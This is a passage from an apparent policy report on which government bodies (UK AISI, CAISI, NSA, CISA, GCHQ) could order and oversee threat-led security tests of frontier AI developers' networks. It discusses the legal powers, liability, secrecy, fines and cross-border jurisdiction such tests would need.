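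The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows some victims of unauthorised access to sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000. Suing the US government is harder, because the law that allows such claims excludes those based on policy judgements, the acts of independent contractors or harm abroad.

The UK government will consult next year on who should be liable for cyber breaches, according to *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026). However, the consultation concerns insecure products and may not cover security testing.

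A testing statute should cover outsiders harmed by a test, such as the clinic. The simplest rule would let them claim compensation from the authority without proving fault. The authority could then recover the money from careless testers, or from a developer that had misdescribed its systems. The clinic neither agreed to the test nor knew about it, so it should not have to work out which of four organisations made the mistake. A test that goes badly wrong could lead to a large claim on public funds, so the authority would need insurance or a levy on developers.

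### Using intelligence from the state

Commercial intelligence companies see much of what hostile states do, but governments have some information that these companies lack. An intelligence service might know that a foreign group has been recruiting engineers at AI companies, or which equipment the group can break into. Without that information, testers may spend months imitating out-of-date attack methods.

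Intelligence services can already warn companies about threats, but a testing authority needs a regular legal route to receive secret material, keep it, and pass it to cleared testers. The testers' employer would also need secure premises. These requirements would limit the choice of testing companies, and foreign specialists might be unable to get clearance.

Even cleared testers will have difficulty debriefing the developer's staff if those staff are not cleared. The testers may have to report a weakness without explaining why they looked for it. The service could supply a version of the scenario with the secret source removed, which would be enough for most repairs.

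The statute should permit the service to share intelligence, but probably not compel it to. If every developer suddenly closes an attack route that only one foreign group was using, the group may guess that it was being watched. The service can judge that risk better than the testing authority can.

### Obtaining the results and keeping them secret

The authority needs to see the full findings, including drafts. If the developer decides what the authority sees, it can reduce a report on stolen administrator passwords to a paragraph about "opportunities to strengthen access management". The authority also has to protect the findings from theft and from disclosure through public records requests or lawsuits against the developer.

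The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has exemptions for commercial interests and for national security, but officials must normally weigh the public interest before using either. Information that another Act forbids them to disclose is exempt without this weighing. Financial regulators benefit from this exemption because the Financial Services and Markets Act makes it an offence to disclose firms' confidential information without a legal ground. A testing statute should contain a similar prohibition. US freedom-of-information law also exempts material that another statute specifically protects, along with properly classified documents and confidential business information.

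Lawsuits are harder to guard against because the developer has its own copy of the report. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing the bank its consultants' report on a data breach. A developer that expects this will want vague reports. US law restricts the use of critical infrastructure information in civil cases if companies submitted it to the government voluntarily, but findings from a compulsory test would be unlikely to qualify.

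A complete ban on using the findings would go too far, because a developer could put every embarrassing fact into a test report and then claim that those facts were secret. It would be fairer to protect the report but let people prove the weaknesses it describes from the developer's own logs and witnesses.

An authority's test reports could be stolen. In January 2024, intruders got into an online system where the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency kept security assessments and plans for chemical plants. The agency found no evidence of theft, but it warned the plants that the intruders might have had access to these documents. A collection of test reports on every frontier developer would be at least as attractive to a hostile state.

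The authority could reduce the danger by reading the full report at the developer's premises and keeping only an edited version, like the one regulators receive under CBEST. Officials would then find it harder to compare developers, because they would have to work from memory and edited documents.

Mitch and colleagues propose that the US regulator publish a yearly report on common gaps without naming the companies. They would also let it name companies that break the rules and describe the violation. It seems reasonable for a testing authority to name a developer that refused a test, but it should describe a weakness only after the developer has fixed it.

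### Requiring repairs and punishing refusal

A developer that learns of a serious weakness may still prefer to put its engineers on the next model. SAFE-AI would set a repair deadline, for example 30 days for a critical failure and 90 for a moderate one, with monthly meetings to check progress. Fines would start at around $100,000 for lesser violations, such as gaps in documentation, and at $10 million for systemic failures. The fine for a systemic failure could grow by $5 million for each day it goes unrepaired.

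Mitch and colleagues suggest capping total fines at a fixed share of annual revenue, such as 2 per cent. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would reach that cap, $400 million, after 78 days, and might accept paying it to launch on time. The regulator could also halt the training or release of frontier models until the developer resolved critical problems, which a company racing its competitors would probably fear more.

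The authority should penalise developers for refusing a test, obstructing it or failing to fix the weaknesses it finds, but not merely because the testers got in. Good testers often do, and a developer that expects to be fined for a successful break-in has a strong reason to keep its weakest systems out of the test.

A government can also put pressure on a developer's customers. The UK has suggested it might ban purchases from risky vendors as part of new measures for essential services (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*). If ministers treated an AI developer that refused a test as a risky vendor, the developer could lose British customers even if all its offices and computers were abroad.

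### One test in three countries

A developer operating in several countries could face a separate test from each government, and each government would then have its own description of the same weaknesses. In finance, the EU avoids some of this duplication by letting authorities accept each other's attestations. An AI testing authority would need the legal power to send findings abroad and to accept foreign tests.

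Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the UK government wants to limit international information sharing under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). A testing authority could use a similar list, provided each partner's law allowed it to keep the findings secret.

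A developer might be based in California, with its weights in a rented data centre in Ireland and some of its staff in London. A US authority would designate the company and order a test under US law. A British authority would act under British law and could most easily enforce its order against a London subsidiary, whose managers may have no control over the Irish machines. An Irish authority acting under Irish or EU law would have a similar problem, since it could enforce an order against the data centre more easily than against the head office.

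The British government may try to extend its powers to foreign AI companies. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a clause tabled in October would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Smith is writing as a critic, and testing a platform could mean a capability evaluation rather than a security test. A company with nothing in Britain could also ignore a British order without much consequence.

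The law of the country ordering the test also governs the approval of its scope, scenarios and testers. The contracts may fall under other laws, such as Californian law for the testers' contract and Irish law for the data centre rental. The rental terms may also forbid some of what the authority has approved.

Now suppose that the testers work from London. They trick a London employee into revealing her password, use it to enter the company's sign-in system in California, and from there reach the servers in Ireland:

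- UK law governs the whole attack, because the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* applies if the tester was in the country when he acted, wherever the computer was.
- US federal law and California's own computer-crime law also govern the entry into the sign-in system.
- Irish law also governs the entry into the servers. Ireland's 2017 Act on information systems requires lawful authority, which can come from the owner or another right holder. The developer probably counts as a right holder for the part it rents, but not for the host's other machines.

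A British statute authorising the test would protect the testers under British law only. Section 10 of the Computer Misuse Act covers UK legislation, so an American or Irish authorisation would not automatically protect them in the UK. Sending British testers to Dublin would not help, because the Act also applies to UK nationals abroad if what they do is an offence there too. Until the UK, the US and Ireland all legislate, the testers need consent from the developer and the host that is valid in all three countries, and the test must stay within that consent.

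Interception rules also differ by location. If the testers read the employee's messages on the London network, UK law applies. In California, US federal law generally allows interception if one party to the communication consents, but state law requires every party's consent if the communication is confidential. Testers may therefore be allowed to read a message in one office but not in another.

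The country that supplies secret intelligence decides who may see it. If the intelligence comes from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, British secrecy law applies, and the control group in California may get only an edited version.

Each authority's copy of the results falls under its own country's disclosure law. American courts can order the developer to produce the copy it holds in California, sometimes even when a foreign secrecy law forbids disclosure. If the results name a London employee who gave away her password, UK data protection law applies to that part.

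The ordering country's law governs the repair deadline and any fine, although the fine is easiest to collect where the developer has money. If the repair involves the host's equipment, the authority must rely on Irish law or the developer's rental contract. The UK, Ireland and the United States would each decide under their own law whether to accept the completed test.

The simplest arrangement would be for a US authority to order this test, because it has jurisdiction over the people who run the company. British and Irish authorities could authorise the parts of the test in their own countries and then accept the result. If the United States did not act, they could still test the London office and the data centre, but they would need the head office's help to test the path between the two sites.

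### Independence, money and staff

An authority with all eight powers could still run poor tests if it depended on people who did not want bad news. The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the latest UK Budget gives the AI Security Institute £120 million, as part of a package of more than £600 million that also funds British AI companies. This is not improper, but officials may find it awkward to tell a minister that a company he is promoting cannot protect its model weights.

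Intelligence services have a different conflict of interest. They sometimes prefer to keep a flaw in widely used software secret so that they can use it against others, whereas a testing authority wants everyone to fix it.

Mitch and colleagues propose a five-member board, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, to oversee major policy and enforcement decisions. Political appointees are only partly independent. Fixed terms would help, and so would requiring the authority to publish how many tests it orders and how many it postpones.

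The PRA and FCA charge fees to the firms they regulate, and an AI testing authority could do the same under a fixed formula. Its funding should not depend on developers' goodwill or a minister's yearly decisions, and the formula would prevent a developer from reducing its payment after a critical report.

The authority might need few people to manage the tests. If it tested five developers every three years, and each test occupied two managers full time for 14 months, the work would total 140 months over a 36-month period, enough for about four managers. It would also need lawyers, secure offices and specialists who could question both the testers and the developer. Mitch and colleagues include experts in AI security, cybersecurity, regulatory compliance and risk analysis among the staff of their proposed regulator. Many of these people could earn several times as much at the companies they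 would oversee.

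## Government AI institutes

Frontier developers already let two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examine their models before release, which makes both obvious candidates for the testing authority. However, neither can order a developer to do anything, and their staff have worked almost entirely on the models rather than on the networks where developers keep them.

### What the institutes are in law

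UK AISI is a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No Act of Parliament created it. Ministers changed its name and emphasis by announcement in February 2025 and could close it the same way. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised legislation to give the institute more independence and make developers' voluntary commitments binding. The government does not appear to have introduced that legislation by December 2026. The clause tabled in October would let ministers inspect AI companies. Ministers could presumably send institute staff, but the institute would still have no powers of its own.

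CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. It began in November 2023 under an executive order from President Biden, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in June the department removed "safety" from the institute's name. In autumn 2026 the department renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump had ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

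Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That money pays for staff, but they have no authority over any company. On 25 June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called the sum insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the work would cost.

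A Senate bill, S. 3952, would also write CAISI into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Neither bill appears to have passed by December 2026. Either would make CAISI harder to abolish, but a developer could still refuse to work with it.

### What developers have agreed to

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Meta, which also trains frontier models, was not among the five companies, and CAISI could not require it to sign.

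*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the new agreements let government evaluators test models before and after release. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because evaluators learn little from a model that refuses every dangerous question.

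The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, according to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, so other agencies presumably lead the classified ones.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has similar arrangements and says it works with companies to test models before and after release. The British government also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025. The memoranda are not legally binding and cover research cooperation with the institute, along with matters such as using the companies' products in public services. The detailed terms on which UK AISI receives models are not public.

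All of this is capability evaluation, which is much faster than threat-led testing. UK AISI's quickest checks take one or two weeks, including the report, and its most thorough ones take several weeks. A threat-led test under DORA can easily take more than a year. Evaluators who are used to reporting before a launch date would have to adjust to projects of that length.

### How close they have come to testing a developer's defences

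There is no public sign that either institute has tried to break into a developer's network. The closest case is probably CAISI's 2025 examination of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. CAISI found two security flaws that could have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

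Those flaws were in a product that OpenAI offered to customers, so finding them did not show whether a thief could reach the weights. The case does suggest that CAISI has people who can find conventional security flaws, and that a developer will act quickly when they report one. UK AISI's staff have related skills, since they built the simulated company network that OpenAI's models attacked this year. But that work is quite different from supervising a covert attack on a real company.

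Both institutes can also give advice. NIST lists a CAISI guide to preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems, which is the closest to official advice on a developer's own operations. *AI Incident Management*, a joint presentation by CAISI's Peter Cihon and a NIST colleague, discusses how organisations should respond when AI systems fail, and cites the White House's AI Action Plan, which calls for including AI in existing response standards (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). Companies can ignore such advice, and CAISI does not check whether they follow it.

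The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bill introduced on 22 October, would add more advice. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that NIST would work with industry on voluntary standards against distillation attacks. In these attacks, outsiders extract a model's abilities, typically by collecting its answers. Distillation doesn't involve taking the weights, so a developer could defend against it perfectly and still have its weights stolen. The bill has gone to the House Science Committee.

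### RAND's plan for a regulator

SAFE-AI, a statute that Mitch and colleagues outlined in 2025, is a detailed plan for giving CAISI legal powers. An Act of Congress would turn CAISI into an AI Safety and Security Institute, which would stay inside the Commerce Department. The department would write the regulations and decide which developers they covered. The institute would set the security requirements, check compliance and punish violations.

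A developer would first register its model through a secure portal and report the amount of computation used in training, which would determine the model's tier. Developers of models in the two higher tiers might also have to assess weaknesses in their systems, staff practices and supply chains, then submit a security plan. Some requirements would specify particular controls, while those for developers of the most powerful models would specify a result, such as preventing sophisticated state attackers from accessing the weights.

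Inspectors would then visit the developer, interview staff and compare the plan with what people do. The developer would have to report serious security incidents within 72 hours and summarise minor ones every quarter. Employees could report violations confidentially.

Mitch and colleagues suggest using red teams from the National Security Agency (NSA) or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which already test defence contractors free of charge, for the government penetration tests of top-tier developers. The testers would report to the institute, which would use the results to improve the developer's security plan. If a developer had broken the rules, the institute would normally start with a corrective plan, and turn to fines, suspension or public naming only if the developer did not carry it out.

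This arrangement works around CAISI's lack of experience in attacking networks, because the institute would oversee tests that others carry out, as the Bank of England does under CBEST. The results-based requirements also suit threat-led testing, because a simulated attack is the best way to check them.

SAFE-AI is still only an outline of a testing law. It leaves open whether the defenders would know about the test, who would write the scenarios, and what would happen if the testers went through a cloud host's machines. Congress would have to settle these points before anyone could run a threat-led test under it.

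### What Congress has proposed

After this summer's incidents with AI agents, pressure grew on Congress to go beyond voluntary testing. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations argued that developers' voluntary commitments cover only what the companies allow. They asked for mandatory, independent audits of AI models.

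Members of Congress disagree about who should do the testing. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give the job to the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and has long experience with nuclear secrets. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in the department's evaluation programme. Violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill went to a Senate committee and does not appear to have got any further.

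Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler prefer the NSA. Their American AI Security Act would require developers to give the agency access to powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The two introduced the bill on 10 November, and it is before two House committees.

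That deadline makes sense for a model review but would not work for a threat-led test, which could continue through several releases. A statute that set a regular testing cycle for each company, as DORA does for banks, would work better.

Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October would have NIST set safety standards, with continuous testing by the government and outside experts. Developers would have to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to assess risks, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The framework sets out principles but has no legislative text, and Roll Call quotes a committee aide as saying that the enforcement mechanism was still to be worked out. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act (unrelated to RAND's plan) would also have NIST lead the testing of models. He proposed it in July as part of a wider framework,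 according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in June, relies more on independent auditors. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him.

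Cantwell also wrote to the White House with the Republican senator Mike Rounds, in a non-binding letter announced on 13 October. They asked it to give CAISI enough money and expertise, and to make sure that CAISI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories could test advanced models independently, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

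As reported, all these proposals concern testing models or auditing their developers, and none would send testers to break into a developer's network. Cantwell's framework could probably include such testing most easily, because a bill based on it could make network security one of the standards that auditors check.

Any of these bills not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still need some Republican votes, since it usually takes 60 senators to end debate and two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Trump's June executive order on access to frontier models explicitly avoids mandatory licensing, so a veto is quite possible.

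### Whether the institutes would do the job well

The best argument for the institutes is that they know which models are worth stealing. An evaluator may learn months before the public that a new model can break into well-defended networks. An authority with that knowledge could test the developer's security before release, or test one developer ahead of another. A cyber agency without access to the models would have to rely on what the developers told it.

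The institutes also have working relationships with developers, which a new authority would need years to build. Developers have trusted them with unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards, and know some of their staff. Microsoft already tests its own models, but its head of responsible AI told CNN that CAISI adds "technical, scientific and national security expertise" (Gold, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Companies can be expected to praise a partner on the day they sign an agreement, but Microsoft's decision to sign is itself some evidence that it values the testing.

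However, these relationships are mostly with the people who build and evaluate models. A threat-led test depends on the people who run a developer's network security, and they may never have met anyone from UK AISI or CAISI.

CAISI in particular is short of money. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University quoted by Gold, says it lacks the staff and computing power that large technology companies have for rigorous testing. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. A small budget matters less for overseeing threat-led tests than for evaluating models. If developers paid the testers, as banks do, CAISI would need only a small staff to oversee the tests. Even $20 million a year could probably cover that, as long as the money did not come out of CAISI's model evaluations.

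The leadership turnover is harder to excuse. A new director lasted only days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. A single threat-led test could take longer than all three appointments. The Associated Press also reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. It has still published an incident guide, which must date from after Trump's September order because its title uses "Super Intelligence".

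Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money. The risk seems to outweigh the benefit for a testing authority, because a political office might want to delay an unwelcome report.

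Both institutes belong to departments that also promote the AI industry. Each British memorandum covers both safety research and the use of a company's products, so the department that might have to fine a developer is also its partner. CAISI's conflict comes from its assigned duties. NIST calls it "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" and tasks it with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". If a British authority wanted help testing an American developer's London office, CAISI might have to decide whether the test counted as such regulation.

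### Whether enforcement powers would cost them access

The institutes currently get some help through voluntary cooperation that a law might not secure. A statute can require a developer to hand over a model, but it is harder to require engineers to answer an evaluator's question the same afternoon, or to mention that a model still in training has started to behave strangely. Today, a researcher who notices that an unreleased model has become much better at hacking might call someone she knows at the institute. If that call could lead to a test order or a fine, the company's lawyers would want to be involved first.

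According to the Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, companies are usually eager to adopt NIST's guidance, which is generally voluntary and developed with industry, but they could become less willing if NIST gained a reputation for punishing companies. Adopting a standard is much less intrusive than letting outsiders attack a company's network, though, so NIST's success with standards does not show that developers would volunteer for a threat-led test.

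Experience in other industries suggests that regulators can punish companies and still work with them. Mitch and colleagues examined seven American security regimes and found that enforcers used penalties sparingly, usually after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. Under the federal programme for chemical plants, auditors worked with each plant on a security plan that suited its site. British banks also keep talking to supervisors who could restrict their business.

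Developers have reason to keep the institutes involved, because they want governments as customers and a favourable government evaluation helps when the public is worried about AI. A statute could also make access to models compulsory, as the Gottheimer bill would. The institutes would therefore probably keep their access but lose some of the developers' candour.

An institute could limit that loss by keeping the officials who manage threat-led tests apart from the staff who evaluate models, much as some central banks separated test teams from supervisors. A statute could also bar fines based solely on information a developer volunteers during a capability evaluation, unless the developer had a duty to report it and did not. A board or a court, rather than the officials who need the developer's help during a test, could decide whether to impose a fine.

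### The institutes measured against the eight powers

Neither institute has any of the eight powers in full.

| Power | UK AISI | CAISI | What a statute must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Designate developers | No | No | A threshold, and a duty to register |
| 2. Order a test and set its date | No | No | A duty to undergo the test |
| 3. Approve scope, scenarios and testers | No; agrees terms for its own evaluations | No; same | A right to block a test until it has approved the plan |
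| 4. Make the intrusion lawful | No | No | Legal protection for testers, including on a host's machines |
| 5. Receive and pass on intelligence | Partly; can use state information in evaluations | Partly; takes part in classified evaluations | A legal route to cleared private testers |
| 6. Obtain full results and keep them secret | Partly; has the results of its own evaluations | Partly; same | A right to security findings, and a ban on disclosing them |
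| 7. Require repairs and penalise refusal | No | No | Deadlines, fines and a way to appeal |
| 8. Share or recognise tests across borders | Partly; works with CAISI on evaluations | Partly; works with UK AISI on evaluations | A list of partners and rules for protecting findings |

Parliament would first have to pass a statute making UK AISI a legal body separate from its department, with a director whom ministers could not easily dismiss. Even with all eight powers, UK AISI would need American help to test much more than a developer's British offices and data centres. It could, however, offer its experience to an American authority.

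CAISI is in the right country but is less well equipped to do the job. Besides granting it the eight powers, Congress would have to give it a director with a fixed term and funding that does not need White House approval, and move its task of resisting foreign regulation to another part of the Commerce Department. Congress could do all this in one Act, but CAISI would still need to hire people who have managed attacks on real networks.

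## Intelligence-linked cyber agencies

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has the experience of real attacks that CAISI lacks. It breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence and helps defend some American ones. Its UK counterpart is GCHQ, whose defensive arm is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, is by contrast a civilian agency that protects federal networks and advises companies but does not spy. All three have staff who understand how states attack networks, but none of them can make a private AI developer accept a test.

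### Whom each agency may test

The NSA's defensive work centres on "national security systems". Section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code defines these as systems that a government agency, or a contractor acting for it, uses for purposes such as intelligence, military command or weapons. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets out rules for protecting them and covers the NSA director's role as their National Manager. A copy of a commercial model that the NSA runs on its own classified network is on a national security system. The developer's machines in a commercial data centre normally fall outside the definition, although they hold the same weights.

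The NSA offers defence contractors free threat intelligence and penetration tests, according to Mitch and colleagues, but contractors have to sign up for them. A developer with a Pentagon contract could probably sign up today, at least for the systems it uses in that work.

The Pentagon has one compulsory power that comes fairly close to what a testing authority would need. Under section 393 of title 10, contractors cleared to hold classified information must report break-ins on certain networks and, on request, give Pentagon staff access to equipment to find out whether the intruders took defence information. This power applies after a real attack and doesn't authorise simulated ones.

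CISA can serve a much wider range of organisations. Section 659 of title 6 lets it give technical help to "non-Federal entities", which includes any AI developer, but only "upon request". CISA may decline such requests. Since 2021 it has also been able to issue subpoenas, but only to identify the owner of a vulnerable system related to critical infrastructure so that it can warn them.

CISA's powers over civilian federal agencies are far stronger. It can issue binding directives to them, and section 3553 of title 44 lets it hunt for weaknesses in their systems without notice or permission. Congress could give CISA a similar power over AI developers, but treating a private company's network like a government department's would be a large step.

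The NCSC has no statute of its own because it is legally part of GCHQ. Section 3 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994 allows GCHQ to advise and assist the government on protecting information. GCHQ may also do this for other organisations or the public, in the UK or elsewhere, where it considers this appropriate. The NCSC could therefore help a developer in London or San Francisco, but the developer would not have to accept.

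GCHQ can also obtain warrants under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to interfere with equipment without the owner's consent. These warrants are for obtaining communications or other information on grounds such as national security. Assessing a British company's defences would fit that purpose poorly, and a company that found out would probably not cooperate much in fixing the weaknesses.

### What government testers know

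Government red teams can use secret intelligence that commercial testers rarely see. Mitch and colleagues describe a Pentagon programme, the Cyber Assessment Program, in which red teams work with several intelligence agencies to build classified reporting into their simulated attacks. The NSA must certify military red teams, and US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in cyberspace, must accredit them. These teams have also worked on isolated classified networks, which resemble the enclosure a careful developer might build for its model weights.

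Since at least 2022, Pentagon red teams have worked with national laboratories and universities to develop assessments of AI systems. Mitch and colleagues think this experience could help the teams test how well model weights are protected. That is plausible, although a team skilled at fooling a model may have learned little about the storage cluster that holds its weights.

Government teams can also run longer tests. In CISA's eight-month exercise against a civilian federal agency, which CISA described in a July 2024 account, the team spent nearly 200 days testing the defences. The testers first got in through an unpatched web server but could not move from there into the agency's main Windows network. They entered that network separately with a deceptive email, found unprotected administrator passwords and took control of the network. They then used the agency's trusted connections to reach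 an outside organisation. The defenders did not notice them at any point in the first phase. A two-month test might have got no further than the web server and produced a fairly reassuring report.

The exercise relied on CISA's power to enter federal networks without notice, and the tested agency belonged to the same government. If the testers had been testing a private developer, they would have needed separate permission to enter the outside organisation.

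Industry experts told Mitch and colleagues that government threat information is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that companies face a confusing number of agency contacts. One complained that officials share too many technical details that companies could obtain themselves and too few assessments that would help executives decide what to spend. In a 2019 survey that Mitch and colleagues cite, only 15 to 18 per cent of respondents named a government programme as their main source of threat intelligence. A threat-led test could avoid some of these problems, because the testers turn the intelligence into an attack and the developer sees the result on its own network.

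### A shortage of testers

The Pentagon's red teams have long had trouble recruiting and keeping people, and Mitch and colleagues report high demand for the teams across the department. Tests of an AI developer would compete for the teams' time with tests of warships and weapons systems.

CISA's red teams shrank in early 2025 during the Trump administration's efficiency reviews. A tester said a cancelled contract had ended a 100-person team. CISA replied that it had removed duplicate contracts and that its red team was still working. By the end of 2025, the agency had lost roughly a third of its staff.

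CISA's duties have since grown. In June 2026 Trump told it to issue new directives for federal systems, expand its security services and help set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations, so it is unclear how the agencies will pay for the extra work. No public data appears to show whether CISA has rebuilt its red teams. Testing a handful of developers would not take many people, but an eight-month campaign against each one every three years would still occupy some of the government's best testers for much of the time.

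### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave the NSA a formal role in assessing frontier models. Section 3 directs the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and other agencies to complete two tasks within 60 days.

The first is to create a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides this after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and others. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

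The second is to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The partners are meant to include critical infrastructure operators, who could use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers get something similar. Officials with access must meet requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

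Stanciuc reports that the White House completed the framework by its August deadline. Section 3 does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval for new models, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the classified benchmarks and the review window as significant institutional architecture. A later president or Congress could make this process compulsory more easily than they could create a new one.

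All of this is capability evaluation. The order declares a policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but section 3 does not provide for testing the developer's network.

The benchmarking could still help a testing authority, because the NSA, like the AI institutes, would learn early which models are most worth stealing. But a classified threshold would be a poor basis for a legal duty, because a developer could hardly challenge a designation in court without knowing how the government made it.

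The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers may decline to take part and that 30 days may be too short to identify some risks. It adds that sensitive information about models would accumulate in federal systems, where hostile actors might try to steal it.

The Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer deciding whether to join a voluntary programme will know that the same government can also use compulsion.

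### Access to "all the models"

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency was talking to leading developers about gaining "access to all the models", according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. The talks were partly about carrying out the June order. Kosiba did not name the companies, say whether any had provided an unreleased model, or confirm that the arrangement was running. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the agency as having a key role in the testing programme.

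Even then, "all" was not meant to include models with publicly available weights. The White House had told developers earlier that month that it would exclude them. The exclusion makes sense for a test of a developer's defences, since nobody needs to steal weights that anyone can download, but less sense for a test of what models can do to other people's networks.

Kosiba also wanted the NSA to buy and use advanced AI faster. The NSA therefore needs the developers as suppliers while it assesses their products. As a testing authority, it would report on the security of companies whose products its staff wanted to use.

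The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also criticises the concentration of roles in the NSA director, who both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. The paper proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure premises and technical staff, and restrictions on their outside work keep them from depending on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

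The proposal concerns model assessments, but it would also suit threat-led tests. A research centre could review the scope of an NSA test and check that the report matched the evidence. The centre would not be fully independent, since the Pentagon would appoint the assessors and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. It would be better if the centre reported to a body outside the Pentagon.

### Help for "willing" companies

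The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued three days after the executive order, comes closest to a government programme for testing developers' defences. He gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint "AI red-team exercises", staff vetting, better security for data centres, and technical support similar to what defence contractors receive.

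The memorandum's phrase "AI red-team exercises" could mean attempts to make a model misbehave, rather than tests of a developer's network. Its reference to support for defence contractors is a stronger basis for network tests, because that support already includes penetration testing. So the NSA could probably test a developer's network under the memorandum if the developer agreed. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* confirms that the effort is voluntary. The memorandum's 120-day period ended in early October, and there is no public sign that any developer has had such a test.

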